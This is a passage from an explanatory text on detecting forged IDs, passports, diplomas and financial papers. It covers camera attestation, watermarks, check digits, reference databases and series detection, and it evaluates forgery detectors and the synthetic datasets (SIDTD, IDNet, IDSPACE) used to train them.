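A bank can avoid some of these difficulties by checking that the picture came from a real camera in an untampered app. Typically, the bank's server sends the app a single-use number. The app takes the picture, and the phone signs the picture and the number together, using a secret key stored in its secure hardware. The phone's maker or operating system vouches for the app and the device in a separate signed statement. The server then verifies the signatures. If someone changes even one pixel after signing, the signature no longer matches, and a recording from an earlier session fails because it contains the wrong number.

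Checking a phone's signed statements doesn't require judging what a forgery looks like, so a better image generator doesn't weaken the check. But it can't protect an ordinary upload page, where the bank has no control over the camera. Some older or modified phones can't provide the statements, even though their owners may be honest. An attacker may also find a weakness in the phone. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on European adult websites, found that four of the eight operators accepting document uploads were vulnerable to fake documents, while two providers detected camera injection.

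A valid signature also doesn't show that the card is genuine. A camera that hasn't been tampered with will sign a photograph of a printed forgery, so the bank still needs copy detectors, even though they are useless against injected files. The two defenses complement each other because capture checks push forgers toward showing the camera a physical object, which leaves traces that copy detectors look for.

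Testing of defenses against injection attacks is less mature than testing of defenses against presentation attacks. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for evaluating defenses against injected biometric data. It treats the way an attacker gets data into the system separately from the false image or video, which is useful because a system may block one route for any image yet leave another open. ISO and IEC have since begun work on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. Both documents concern biometric data such as faces, so a vendor that passes such a test for its selfie check has not shown that its document capture is secure, particularly if the document goes through a different part of the app.

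### Watermarks and signed records of origin

Some companies that run image generators add a watermark, a pattern in the pixels that is too faint to see but that software can detect. Others attach provenance data, a signed record of which program made the picture and what happened to it afterward. The signature covers a digital fingerprint of the image, so the record fails verification if someone moves it to a different picture.

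A bank that finds such a mark on a supposed photograph of a license has good reason to investigate. The mark isn't quite proof of fraud, because some honest people use AI tools to sharpen or crop a picture, and those tools may add the same mark.

A missing mark doesn't prove that an image is genuine or that it is forged. A forger may have used template software, edited the picture by hand, or used a locally run model that adds no mark. If the generator did add one, it may have been lost when the image was screenshotted, converted to another file format or printed. Ordinary photographs of genuine cards usually have no mark either.

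The absence of a mark is only weak evidence that an image is genuine. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a bank receives 1,000 images, of which 50 are forged. A generator that adds marks made 20 of the forgeries, and the mark survives in 10. Checking for marks is worthwhile because it catches those 10, but 40 of the remaining 990 images are still forged, or 4.0%, compared with 5% before the check.

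Cameras can attach signed records too, and these are more useful to a bank because honest applicants have a reason to keep them. If most phones signed their photographs, a bank could ask for the signature and check further when it was missing. As with capture checks in an app, the record would establish that a camera took the picture, but the card in the picture could still be forged.

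## Checking IDs and certificates against rules and records

A signed photograph can still show a card with a false birth date. To catch this, a bank has to check the card's contents against the rules for such documents or records someone else keeps.

### The check digit in a passport number

The machine-readable zone (MRZ) at the bottom of a passport's photo page contains check digits, which software can recalculate from the characters around them. *Specifications Common to all MRTDs*, ICAO's standard for machine-readable travel documents, sets out the rule. Digits keep their own value, the letters A to Z count as 10 to 35, and the filler character < as zero. The software multiplies each value by 7, 3 or 1, repeating in that order from left to right, and adds the products. The last digit of the sum is the check digit.

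ICAO's *Specifications for Machine Readable Passports (MRPs) and other TD3 Size MRTDs* includes a specimen passport from the imaginary country of Utopia, with the number L898902C3 and the check digit 6:

| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
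| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, so the check digit is 6.

Check digits exist mainly to catch reading errors. If software misreads one digit as another, the check digit no longer fits, because the weights 7, 3 and 1 share no factor with 10. Check digits also catch two neighboring digits in the wrong order, unless the digits differ by exactly 5, like 1 and 6. They miss a few confusions between letters and digits. For example, G counts as 16, so misreading it as a 6 gives the same check digit.

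The same arithmetic catches a careless forger. The specimen's birth date, 740812, has the check digit 2. If someone changes only the year, to 84, the software calculates 9 and flags the passport. But the formula is public and template software can apply it too, so a correct check digit is almost no evidence that the passport is genuine, although a wrong one is good evidence of an error or a forgery. A passport's lower line has five check digits, including one calculated over most of the line, but none of them depends on the holder's name, nationality or sex.

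### Fields that should agree

Inspection systems also compare the MRZ with the printed text above it. If a forger changed only the printed birth date, the two won't match. A license's barcode allows the same comparison, though a barcode without a digital signature can contain whatever the forger typed, as the Delhi police found with their test Aadhaar card.

The comparison must tolerate some differences, because the MRZ allows only plain capital letters. O'Connor becomes OCONNOR, and a long name is cut short. Müller may appear as MUELLER, MULLER or MUXXLLER. ICAO counts 32 ways to write the Arabic name Mohammed in Latin letters, so the spelling on an honest customer's passport can easily differ from the one on their bank application.

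Genuine passports contain errors too. The known errors that ICAO lists include an MRZ birth date that doesn't match the printed one and a country of birth entered in place of citizenship. Countries can publish signed lists of such errors when they affect thousands of passports. A bank that ignores these lists may reject people because of their government's error.

### Reference collections and lists of stolen documents

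The Council of the European Union runs PRADO, a public register of authentic passports, identity cards, residence permits and similar documents. It has pictures and descriptions of their security features, so a clerk who receives an unfamiliar ID can check whether that version exists and where its hologram should be. Forgers can also use the register, but the Council keeps a fuller version for officials.

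A checker has to know which document to look up, which isn't trivial when the United States alone has at least 886 ID layouts (Li, Ren and colleagues, *Layout-Aware Representation Learning for Open-Set ID Fraud Discovery*, 2026). The researchers work at the identity-verification company Persona, and their software identified Canadian layouts correctly 99.83% of the time. However, the test covered only 19 common layouts, and a clerk mostly needs help with rare ones. *Classification of Unseen Identity Documents for Document Forensics* (2026) uses images from a law enforcement agency to test a system that searches a large collection for the most similar documents and takes the type and country from those. In principle, such a system can recognize a new version as soon as someone adds an example.

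INTERPOL's database of stolen and lost travel documents lists individual documents rather than types of document. The issuing country enters the number, and a match is a strong reason to stop, however good the picture looks. But the database helps only if someone searches it. In March 2014 two men boarded Malaysia Airlines flight 370 with stolen Austrian and Italian passports that were both in the database. INTERPOL found that no country had searched for either one before the flight left. Police and border officers can search the database directly, but most banks can't. Some countries do publish their own lists of invalid document numbers.

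A number that isn't on a list may belong to a valid passport, to a stolen one whose owner hasn't noticed, or to no passport at all. Checking with the issuer is a better way to catch invented numbers. In Australia, a business can send the details from a passport, driver's license or birth certificate to the government's Document Verification Service, which reports whether they match the issuer's record. Unless the issuer also compares the portrait, a match shows only that the details are real. According to *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents*, remote checks increasingly rely on the image of the document instead of access to issuers' records.

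### Comparing applications with each other

A forger who finds a document that works has good reason to use it again. In Resistant AI's *Document fraud*, the detection firm describes fraudsters who turn one successful set of forged documents into hundreds of variants and open an account with each. It adds that a company often discovers this only by comparing all the documents it has received. Resistant AI sells software for the purpose, but the reasoning is sound. One license on a wooden table is unremarkable. Fifty licenses in different names, all with the same scratch on the table and the same shadow, must have a common source. (Two licenses on the same table may just belong to a married couple.)

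Police have used this idea on seized documents for years. *An efficient method to detect series of fraudulent identity documents* (Lugon Moulin, Weyermann and Baechler, 2022) describes a Swiss database that compares the visual characteristics of forged documents to find series. *The potential of using the forensic profiles of Australian fraudulent identity documents* (Devlin) applies the same approach in Australia, as an alternative to treating each forgery as a separate crime.

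Li and colleagues automated the comparison with a network that turns each ID image into a list of 512 numbers. They first trained it to reconstruct images of US IDs with 60% of each image hidden. Then they used 15,000 labeled US IDs to train it to give similar lists only to IDs with the same layout. A genuine ID's list should be close to those of others of its type. Forgeries from one template, with the same odd font or color, should have lists that are close to each other but some distance from those of genuine IDs.

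To measure how well the layouts separated, they calculated

*s* = (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*)

for each ID, where *a* is its average distance from IDs with the same layout and *b* its average distance from those with the nearest other layout. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The average was 0.311 for real Canadian IDs and 0.688 for the invented cards in FantasyID. Real photographs are evidently much messier, which is another reason to be careful with results on invented cards.

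The researchers then grouped 20,448 real Canadian IDs by similarity. Three dense groups lay far from all the main genuine layouts, and investigators found printed copies of passports in them. The groups contained 276 confirmed frauds. Persona's existing detectors and its links between accounts had missed 222 of them.

That is an impressive catch, but it is unclear how well the result generalizes. Nobody knew how many of the 20,448 IDs were fraudulent, so the share that the grouping missed is unknown. Li and colleagues also don't report how many genuine IDs the investigators had to examine. Each group corresponded to a different passport layout, so the groups may reflect the type of passport more than a common forger. Printed passports may also be easier to separate from ordinary Canadian IDs than good forgeries of those IDs would be.

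An investigator can also start from one confirmed forgery and look at its nearest neighbors. Li and colleagues report that this exposed related forgeries with no device or account details in common, but they don't say how many.

Similarity alone is a poor reason to reject anyone. A set of 20,448 IDs contains about 209 million pairs, so software that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would still produce about 209 false links. The IDs farthest from the center of their group included screen copies and paper prints, but also photographs that were just blurred or dark. Grouping still saves investigators time, because they can look at a few members of a group before deciding whether to examine the rest.

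### Diplomas, birth certificates and financial papers

Most of the checks so far depend on a limited number of issuers with fixed formats. Supporting papers, such as birth certificates and payslips, rarely have either. In 2000, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services counted more than 6,000 offices that issued birth certificates and over 14,000 versions in circulation. Payslips are even harder to check, because an employer can design its own, change it at any time and print it on plain paper, and no reference database like PRADO covers them.

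Some forgers alter a genuine file, for instance by raising the balance on a bank statement, while others invent the issuer. In 2017 an executive of the Pakistani company Axact pleaded guilty in New York over a scheme that sold diplomas from fictitious schools and colleges and took about $140 million from its customers. A checker can expose such a diploma by looking up the school in a list of accredited institutions, even though there is no original to compare it with.

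A third kind of false certificate comes from a real institution. In January 2023, US prosecutors charged 25 people over the sale of more than 7,600 nursing diplomas by three Florida schools. The buyers had not completed the required courses, but about 2,400 of them passed the national licensing exam. An image detector could not have caught these diplomas because the documents themselves had not been forged or altered.

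Image generators have made receipts especially easy to fake. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, told the Financial Times that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it saw in September 2025, up from none the year before. Some of that rise may come from better detection. Researchers have only recently built large test sets for such images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multi-Domain Benchmark* that earlier sets mostly contain pictures of objects. *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image* (2026) introduces a much larger dataset of counterfeit text images, partly because existing detectors fail to generalize.

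### Examining the file and the sums

A PDF bank statement usually records which program made it and when someone last changed it. Some editing programs save a change by adding new material at the end of the file without removing the old, so an examiner can sometimes recover the original balance. Software can also compare the file with other statements from the same bank. If the others came from the bank's own system and this one came from a photo editor, someone should take a closer look, though the customer may have an innocent explanation, such as having combined several months into one file. A screenshot or photograph of the statement keeps none of this evidence.

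The figures should also add up. Suppose a statement shows an opening balance of $1,200, a salary of $2,400, payments of $1,900 and a closing balance of $1,700. If a forger changes only the salary, to $4,200, the closing balance should be $3,500, and simple software will detect the mismatch. On a payslip, gross pay minus deductions should equal net pay, and the bank statement should show a deposit of that amount. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a fixed length in each country and two check digits based on division by 97, so a random change goes undetected only about one time in 97.

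As with passports, these rules are public, and a forger can satisfy them using a spreadsheet. A check that compares several documents is harder to defeat than a check of one, because the forger has to keep every date and amount consistent across all of them.

### The GenText-Forensics challenge

The GenText-Forensics Challenge (2026), a competition at a multimedia conference in Rio de Janeiro, tested whether software could find altered text in documents of many kinds and explain what was wrong. The dataset behind it, described in the GenText-Forensics Challenge's *Datasets*, has more than 20,000 images, and the rules in the GenText-Forensics Challenge's *Challenge Significance* barred entrants from training on any outside data. Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, give the scoring formula:

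score = 0.30 × detection + 0.40 × localization + 0.15 × explanation + 0.15 × report quality.

The explanation part measures how closely the software's wording resembles an expert's, and a language model rates the report's quality, so almost a third of the score depends on the writing.

*Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a pixel detector marks suspicious areas and a language model discards the false alarms. Some forgeries left nothing for the detector to find, because one cleanly printed word or number had replaced another. To catch these, a second language model separately reads the whole text for contradictions, such as totals that don't match their parts, a birth date in the future, an ID number of the wrong length, or a name with two spellings.

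The first language model raised the average overlap between marked and altered areas from 64.0% to 66.7%, while networks that judged the same areas by appearance alone lowered it to 61.1%. Koltsov and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a marked area was really altered often requires reading the words around it. Their pixel detector also tended to wrongly mark logos, stamps and seals, which would be a problem for diplomas and birth certificates.

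Checking a document for contradictions can also produce false alarms. The organizers' sample report treats a 5:00 a.m. meeting as a sign of forgery because it supposedly contradicts standard business practice, but some people do meet at that hour. A total that doesn't add up is much better evidence than a detail that merely seems unusual.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took second place with the system described in *Evidence-Guided Detection, Localization and Explanation for Text-Centric Image Forensics*. On images they had held back from training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on genuine and on forged images) was 99.6%, and its scores for detection, localization and explanation added up to 0.699 out of a possible 0.85. On the organizers' hidden images, its full score, which also includes report quality, was 0.638 out of 1. Detection, localization and explanation can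 account for at most 0.638 of that score, so the system did worse on them than it had on the held-back images, unless the organizers calculated those parts quite differently.

Liu and colleagues also tried a general vision-language model by itself. After training on the competition's images, it had a balanced accuracy of 98%. But the areas it marked overlapped the altered ones by only 27%, so a reviewer who relied on its marks would often look in the wrong place.

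Wong and colleagues report that SEED placed third, and Koltsov and colleagues report the same for their system. SEED starts with DINOv3, the pretrained network that PADCore also uses, and changes it as little as possible. A layer that turns 1,024 numbers into 1,024 others has a table of 1,024 × 1,024 weights, a little over a million. SEED leaves the table fixed and adds the product of two lists of 1,024 numbers each, so it learns only 2,048 numbers for that layer. This is meant to make it harder for the detector to memorize quirks of its training images.

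Wong and colleagues then tested SEED on four collections from outside the competition.

| Collection | Contents | F1, detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPIC-13 | Text in photographs of scenes, edited with one method | 0.930 |
| OSTF | Text in photographs of scenes, edited with eight AI models | 0.832 |
| T-SROIE | Scanned receipts with AI-edited text | 0.738 |
| RTM | Documents altered by hand and by software | 0.207 |

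SEED's F1 was 0.992 on 1,000 images drawn from its own training data. The very low result on RTM is troubling because ordinary document fraud includes a lot of manual editing.

More restrained training improved the results. An early version had an average F1 of 0.381 across the four collections. Smaller batches of images raised it to 0.502, and halving the number of training steps raised it to 0.574. The reduction to two short lists per layer contributed least, raising it to 0.585.

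### Asking the issuer

An employer who doubts a diploma can ask the university. In the United States, many universities confirm degrees and dates of attendance through the National Student Clearinghouse. If the diploma is digitally signed, the employer can confirm the issuer without contacting anyone. A lender can often get account data directly from the bank, with the customer's consent, instead of relying on a statement.

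The checker should find the issuer's contact details independently. In 2024 a student at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania pleaded guilty to forgery after winning admission and a full scholarship with false papers, including a death certificate for his father, who was alive. He had reportedly also set up an email address in the name of his school's principal, so a university that wrote to that address would have reached the student instead.

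Confirmation also depends on an honest issuer with complete records. The Florida nursing schools sold transcripts along with the diplomas, so they might have told an employer who asked that a degree was valid. Other schools have closed or lost their files in a war, and their graduates may be unable to prove that their degrees are genuine.

### From a forged birth certificate to a genuine passport

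A birth certificate matters more than most supporting papers because people use it to get other documents. A passport office that accepts a forged one will issue a genuine passport with false details. That passport will have correct check digits and match the pictures in PRADO. Even the issuer will confirm it, because the false identity is now in its records.

In 2010, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office submitted seven passport applications with false papers that included birth certificates. The State Department noticed two of the frauds and issued five passports, two of which it recovered from the mail. The test shows that false papers could be used to get a genuine passport, but seven applications are too few to estimate how often this would work, and the department may well have improved since.

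A passport office can catch many forged birth certificates by checking each certificate against the register of births. This check doesn't catch an impostor who obtains a genuine certificate for someone else. US immigration and passport staff told the inspector general in 2000 that 85 to 90% of the birth certificate fraud they encountered was of this kind. The certificate matches the register, and it has no portrait to compare with the applicant. To catch the impostor, the office needs other evidence, such as a death record for the person named on the certificate or an earlier passport with a different face.

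## Training detectors on generated forgeries

A detector learns from examples, so building one requires many pictures of both genuine and forged documents. Hardly anyone outside a few companies and government agencies has either. Most researchers therefore train detectors on documents that they or a program have made.

### Why real documents are scarce

Boned, Talarmain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Synthetic dataset of ID and Travel Documents* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits publication to documents whose holders have explicitly agreed. Few people want their passport published online. Das and colleagues add that rules on cross-border transfers, cloud processing and ethical review make it hard for organizations to share images even privately.

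Recruiting volunteers is possible but expensive. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people to try commercial identity checks with their own documents and selfies. *IDSPACE* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cost of such a study rises in proportion to its coverage, and that organizers have little control over image quality. Volunteers also supply only genuine documents.

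Papers disagree about whether genuine or forged images are scarcer. Boned and colleagues describe forgeries as scarce compared with genuine documents, while Das and colleagues describe attack images as abundant and genuine ones as scarce. Both can be right, because scarcity depends on who is collecting the images. A bank receives far more genuine documents than forged ones, whereas a university researcher can photograph any number of screen copies but has no lawful way to collect 10,000 real licenses. Even companies run short of forgeries. When Boned and colleagues tested detectors on 1,000 real documents from the identity-verification company IDnow and 1,000 forgeries, they had made most of the forgeries themselves by copying text fields or swapping portraits.

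The lack of genuine images may be the more serious problem. Das and colleagues report that in Tapia and Busch's experiments, the quality of the genuine images affected generalization more than the number of attacks did.

Blacking out personal details before publishing document images can also hide the forgeries that detectors are meant to find. *IDNet* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on generated West Virginia licenses. Without redaction, detectors were 98.65% accurate on morphed portraits and 100% accurate on altered text. With the personal fields blacked out, accuracy fell to 50% on both, which is no better than chance, because the forgeries were in those fields. *IDNet* also tested adding random noise to the whole image. Light noise left accuracy at 90.30% for morphs and 98.99% for text, but the personal details were still easy to recognize. Heavier noise hid them better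 but reduced accuracy to 52.55% for morphs and 50% for text.

Blacking out works better against printed and screen copies, as FakeIDet showed with its patches of Spanish cards, because copying leaves traces all over the card.

### Templates, textures and image translation

The simplest substitute for a real document is a blank template filled in with an invented person's details. IDNet uses a computer-generated portrait for each person, then chooses details to match, such as a birth date that fits the apparent age. The computing for 837,060 images cost about $69.

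A generated image is too clean to train a copy detector because it lacks the traces that a printer, screen or camera leaves. One solution is to add them afterward. A simple program can draw an artificial pattern over the card. Texture transfer instead lays the noise pattern of a particular device over the clean image, which makes the traces more realistic but also specific to that device.

A neural network can learn the whole change from examples. Some networks need matched pairs: the same card as a clean image and as a screen copy, lined up exactly. CycleGAN avoids this and needs only a pile of clean images and a separate pile of copies. It trains a network *G* that turns clean images into copies, and a network *F* that turns copies into clean images. Two more networks judge whether the results look like real members of each pile. In simplified form, *G* and *F* try to minimize

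realism penalty + λ(|*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*| + |*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*|),

where *x* is a clean image, *y* is a copy, and λ sets how much the second part counts.

The second part keeps the card's content intact. If *G* added convincing moiré but also changed one name into another, *F* could not recover the original name, so *F*(*G*(*x*)) would differ from *x* and the penalty would rise. The easiest way to satisfy both parts is usually to change the texture and leave the layout and lettering alone.

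StyleGAN2 generates whole cards from random numbers. It is trained by pitting a network that makes images against another that learns to distinguish them from real ones. It has to learn everything about the card, including the small text, which takes a lot of data. When Xie and colleagues adapted a pretrained StyleGAN2 to 40 Albanian identity cards, it failed to produce meaningful cards. They estimate that networks of this kind need hundreds or thousands of good images, but a researcher with thousands of real cards would have much less need for generated ones.

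*Synthetic ID Card Image Generation for Improving Presentation Attack Detection* (Benalcazar, Tapia and colleagues, 2022) compared four of these methods: drawn textures, texture transfer, CycleGAN and a version of StyleGAN2 designed for small datasets. Das and colleagues report that texture transfer and CycleGAN produced the most useful training images. Both start with a card whose content is already correct and add the traces that real copying leaves, which a copy detector has to learn. The result is probably less relevant to detectors of edited text, because copying traces don't help them.

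*Open-Set* (Markham, Espín and colleagues, 2023) continued this work with public data and four image-translation networks. Das and colleagues say the result confirms that CycleGAN helps detectors handle attacks they haven't seen, and they cite it as evidence that convincing pictures don't necessarily make good training examples.

### A generator that trains against the detector

These methods generate the forgeries before training the detector, so the detector may learn the quirks of one batch. *A distortion model guided adversarial surrogate for recaptured document detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead puts a CycleGAN-based generator inside the training process, so that it keeps producing new distortions as the detector improves.

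Training of this general kind looks for

min_*w* max_*g* *L*(*w*, *g*),

where *w* stands for the detector's weights, *g* for the generator's, and *L* for the detector's average penalty. The detector adjusts *w* to reduce the penalty and the generator adjusts *g* to increase it.

For example, suppose the detector gives a generated screen copy a score of 0.05, close to "certainly an attack". The penalty from the earlier section, −ln(1 − *p*), is then only 0.05. The generator alters the distortion until the score rises to 0.60 and the penalty to 0.92. This higher penalty makes training adjust the detector more in response to the copy. Once the detector has learned to recognize it, the generator searches for another weakness.

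The generator's distortions have to stay close to what real printers, screens and cameras produce. Otherwise, the easiest way for it to beat the detector would be to add no distortion at all, and a detector trained on the resulting clean cards, labeled "attack", would start rejecting genuine ones. This limit means the method can prepare a detector for variations on known kinds of copying, but not for a forgery that involves no copying, such as an edited file.

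### What the public datasets contain

Most public research on identity documents builds on a family of datasets called MIDV. The first, MIDV-500, has 500 short videos of 50 documents, each of a different type. MIDV-2020 has 1,000 different documents, 100 each of ten types. Their makers wanted to help software find faces and read text, so they included no forgeries. They also included no real documents. For MIDV-2020, they invented the people, printed the cards on glossy photo paper and laminated them.

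Boned and colleagues built the SIDTD dataset by treating the MIDV-2020 documents as genuine and adding 1,222 altered versions. In most of these, software erased a text field and rewrote it in another font. In the rest, a field from one document replaced a field in another. They also printed 191 of the forgeries and asked colleagues to film them with their own phones.

IDNet is much larger than SIDTD. It covers 20 document types from the United States and Europe, with 5,979 invented people for each type. Each person has one unaltered document and six forged ones, which gives 20 × 5,979 × 7 = 837,060 images. The forgeries include the two kinds in SIDTD, plus face morphs, replaced portraits, altered text and combinations of these.

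| Dataset | What counts as genuine | What counts as forged | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIDV-2020 | 1,000 printed cards of invented people | Nothing | Forgeries; real security features |
| SIDTD | The MIDV-2020 cards | 1,222 edited images, 191 of them also printed and filmed | Morphs; wholly generated cards; real security features |
| IDNet | 119,580 generated images | 717,480 edited versions | Photographs of any card; printed and screen copies |

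The "genuine" documents in the table are all synthetic, so most definitions in this field would class them as forgeries. Gonzalez and Tapia, for instance, counted synthetic cards as attacks. A detector trained on SIDTD or IDNet is trained to distinguish invented cards from altered invented cards, and its users have to assume that real cards differ from altered real cards in a similar way.

Other datasets have different limitations. FMIDV adds forgeries to MIDV-2020, but only ones made by moving pieces of the background pattern. The Brazilian BID dataset is based on 28,800 images of authentic documents, but the images were altered and the faces blurred, so it can't help with portrait fraud.

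The size of the training set matters. Guan and colleagues trained three networks on Finnish cards from IDNet, the larger dataset, and all three were 100% accurate on SIDTD's Finnish cards. Networks trained on SIDTD and tested on IDNet were only 67.2% accurate for Finnish cards and 67.7% for Greek passports.

The failure may be worse than it looks from these figures. All three networks got identical scores on the Finnish cards, and again on the Greek passports. If the test images kept IDNet's proportions, with two kinds of forgery for each unaltered document, two-thirds were forged, and a detector that called everything forged would score about 66.7%. The networks trained on SIDTD had probably learned to call nearly everything forged.

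Guan and colleagues also have encouraging evidence from real faces. They trained a morph detector on IDNet's artificial portraits and tested it on three sets of morphs made from photographs of real people. Its accuracy on each set is in the first row:

| Trained on | FRLL | FERET | FRGC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDNet portraits (artificial) | 92.8% | 79.1% | 82.0% |
| FRLL (real) | 98.3% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
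| FERET (real) | 94.6% | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| FRGC (real) | 93.3% | 80.5% | 87.2% |

Training on a real dataset gave the best results on that same dataset. On the other two, it beat training on artificial portraits by at most about two percentage points, and training on FRLL did slightly worse than training on the artificial portraits. Artificial faces therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for real faces from another dataset. These images showed only the portrait, not the surrounding card.

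### IDSPACE

IDNet chose fonts and text positions by searching for the combination that made the generated image look most like the original document. IDSPACE, a later project by Xie and colleagues, found that visual similarity wasn't enough, because detectors often gave different results for a generated card and the card it imitated, even when the two looked alike.

The generator *G* combines a template *T*, personal data *d*, and rendering settings θ into an image, *G*_θ(*d*, *T*). The user chooses the data, for example by asking for equal numbers of men and women, and can also specify the kinds of forgery. The software sets θ, which includes the font, the text's color and position, and, for imitation scans, noise and blur.

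To choose the settings, IDSPACE needs a few sample documents *x*₁ to *x*_m from the collection it is imitating, which Xie and colleagues call the target domain. It also needs one or more detectors *f*₁ to *f*_l that someone has already trained on that collection. It then looks for

θ* = argmax_θ [λ₀*S*(θ) + λ₁*A*₁(θ) + … + λ_l*A*_l(θ)],

where

*S*(θ) = (1/*m*) Σ_i similarity(*x*_i, *G*_θ(*d*_i, *T*)),

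*A*_k(θ) = share of the *m* samples for which *f*_k(*x*_i) = *f*_k(*G*_θ(*d*_i, *T*)).

*S* measures how much each generated card looks like the sample with the same personal data. *A*_k measures how often detector *k* gives the two cards the same verdict. Xie and colleagues set λ₀ to 1 and give the detectors equal weights that sum to 1, so visual similarity counts as much as agreement across all the detectors.

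Suppose one group of settings gives a visual similarity of 0.95 and the detectors agree on only 50% of the cards, for a total of 1.45. Another gives a similarity of 0.93 and agreement on 90%, for a total of 1.83. IDSPACE chooses the second group because its total is higher, although a search based on visual similarity alone would choose the first.

Trying every combination of settings would take too long, so the software uses Bayesian optimization. It builds a rough statistical estimate of the total from the settings it has already tried and uses that estimate to choose a promising combination. It then generates the cards, measures the real total, updates the estimate and repeats.

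#### Why looks alone fail

The similarity measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two small patches *x* and *y*, it is

SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + *c*₁)(2σ_xy + *c*₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + *c*₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + *c*₂)),

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance, σ_xy the covariance between the two patches, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. The score for a picture is the average over its patches.

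Averaging the patch scores hides differences in small areas. If a birth date covers 1% of a card and its patches score only 0.3 while the others match perfectly, the whole card still scores 0.993. But a wrongly rendered birth date is the kind of error a forgery detector is meant to catch. The problem is greater in scans, where the card fills only about 20% of the picture. For scanned Albanian cards, settings chosen by appearance alone produced 51% agreement. When the search also used detectors, the average agreement was between 96% and 99%.

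#### How large the gains were

For the main test, Xie and colleagues imitated Albanian identity cards. They measured how often a detector gave the same verdict on a generated card and on the target card with the same data:

| Target cards used for tuning | CycleGAN | AI inpainting | Looks alone | IDSPACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 54.6% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 80.6% |
| 20 | 54.2% | 50.0% | 17.0% | 94.4% |
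| 40 | 53.2% | 49.6% | 53.8% | 95.1% |

If half the target cards are forged and the detector classifies the target cards correctly, its verdicts on the generated and target cards will match about 50% of the time even if it gives every generated card the same verdict. The CycleGAN and inpainting results are close to 50%, perhaps because the detector responded only to traces left by the generators. Settings chosen by looks alone produced 17% agreement, far below chance, so they must have reversed many of the detector's verdicts.

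The IDSPACE column favors the method because the same detector guided the search and measured the result, though on different cards. In a separate, more informative experiment with five detectors, average agreement was 15 to 45 percentage points higher with IDSPACE than with the other three methods, depending on the method and on which detectors guided the search. When ResNet50 was the only guide, the other four detectors agreed on 90% to 100% of cards. When Inception-v3 was the only guide, ViT-Large agreed on 61%, worse than the 73% it reached with no guide. A poor choice of guide can evidently fit the cards to one detector's peculiarities.

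Detectors were also more accurate when trained on IDSPACE's images than on IDNet's. In tests on moved text fields in the target collection, DenseNet's accuracy rose from 87.3% to 95.4%, the largest of four relative gains, at about 9%. EfficientNet's accuracy rose from 98.7% to 99.6%.

The target domain for these gains was MIDV-2020 and SIDTD, so the samples that Xie and colleagues call real were cards of invented people. The results show that IDSPACE can imitate a research dataset, which is probably easier than imitating photos of worn licenses taken in thousands of homes. The claim that two samples are enough also applies only to the tuning. The guiding detectors had already been trained on half of the target collection, or about 100 images for each type of document.

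A bank could supply both from its own files. It could then give an outside tester a set of invented customers on whom its detectors would behave much as they do on real ones. No result yet shows how well this would work.

Xie and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to separate their generated cards from "real" ones. Its accuracy was between 47% and 59%, close to chance. Since the "real" cards came from the same research collection, this is weak evidence that the images would pass for government documents.

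### How realistic images teach the wrong lesson

Researchers often judge generated images by how closely they resemble real ones. Das and colleagues note that the field has no standard measure of how much a detector learns from generated images, and a detector may not learn more from images that look more realistic.

IDNet's generated documents had an average SSIM of 0.888 with official samples showing the same details. In a check on one type of card, its forged versions had an SSIM of 0.94 to 0.99 with their unaltered originals. By this measure, the generated documents differ more from real ones than the forgeries differ from their originals. This is one reason a detector trained on the smaller differences may respond unpredictably to real documents.

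A detector may also learn what a forgery looks like on only one template. Guan and colleagues' morph detector for West Virginia licenses was 98.65% accurate on those licenses but only 50.55% accurate on Arizona's, although both sets used the same collection of faces. The West Virginia portrait is opaque and in color, while the Arizona portrait is transparent and in one color. The detector had apparently learned how morphing changes a West Virginia portrait, which did not help it detect morphs on Arizona licenses.

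A detector trained on Finnish cards with mixed forgeries failed more strikingly. It was 100% accurate on Finnish cards but 13.35% accurate on Albanian passports. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the signs of forgery it learned from the Finnish cards usually led to the wrong answer on the Albanian passports.

The way researchers make the forgeries can also mislead a detector. When IDNet replaces a portrait, the new one comes from 4,021 photographs that its makers had rejected as unsuitable for identity documents, 80% of them because of the angle of the head. A detector can do well by learning to recognize bad passport photos, but it would then accept a forger's correctly posed portrait and reject some genuine documents whose holders had tilted their heads. This also explains why detection carried over from West Virginia to Arizona licenses best for portrait replacement, since a tilted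 head looks much the same on any license. Accuracy fell only from 88.95% to 71.20%.

SIDTD has a similar weakness. Its makers never align a pasted field perfectly, so a detector may learn to look for the misalignment. Its videos are an even less reliable test, because the genuine and forged cards came from different laboratories, printers and phones. A network could use those differences to tell the two groups apart without finding the altered field, much as detectors could use file compression in FantasyID. This may explain why all five networks that Boned and colleagues tested were at least 97.5% accurate on the videos, including one that was only 55% accurate on the digital images.

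When Boned and colleagues trained the networks on documents from six countries and tested them on those from the other four, accuracy was between 53% and 64%. They also saw a drop on IDnow's real documents, so the problem isn't limited to invented cards.

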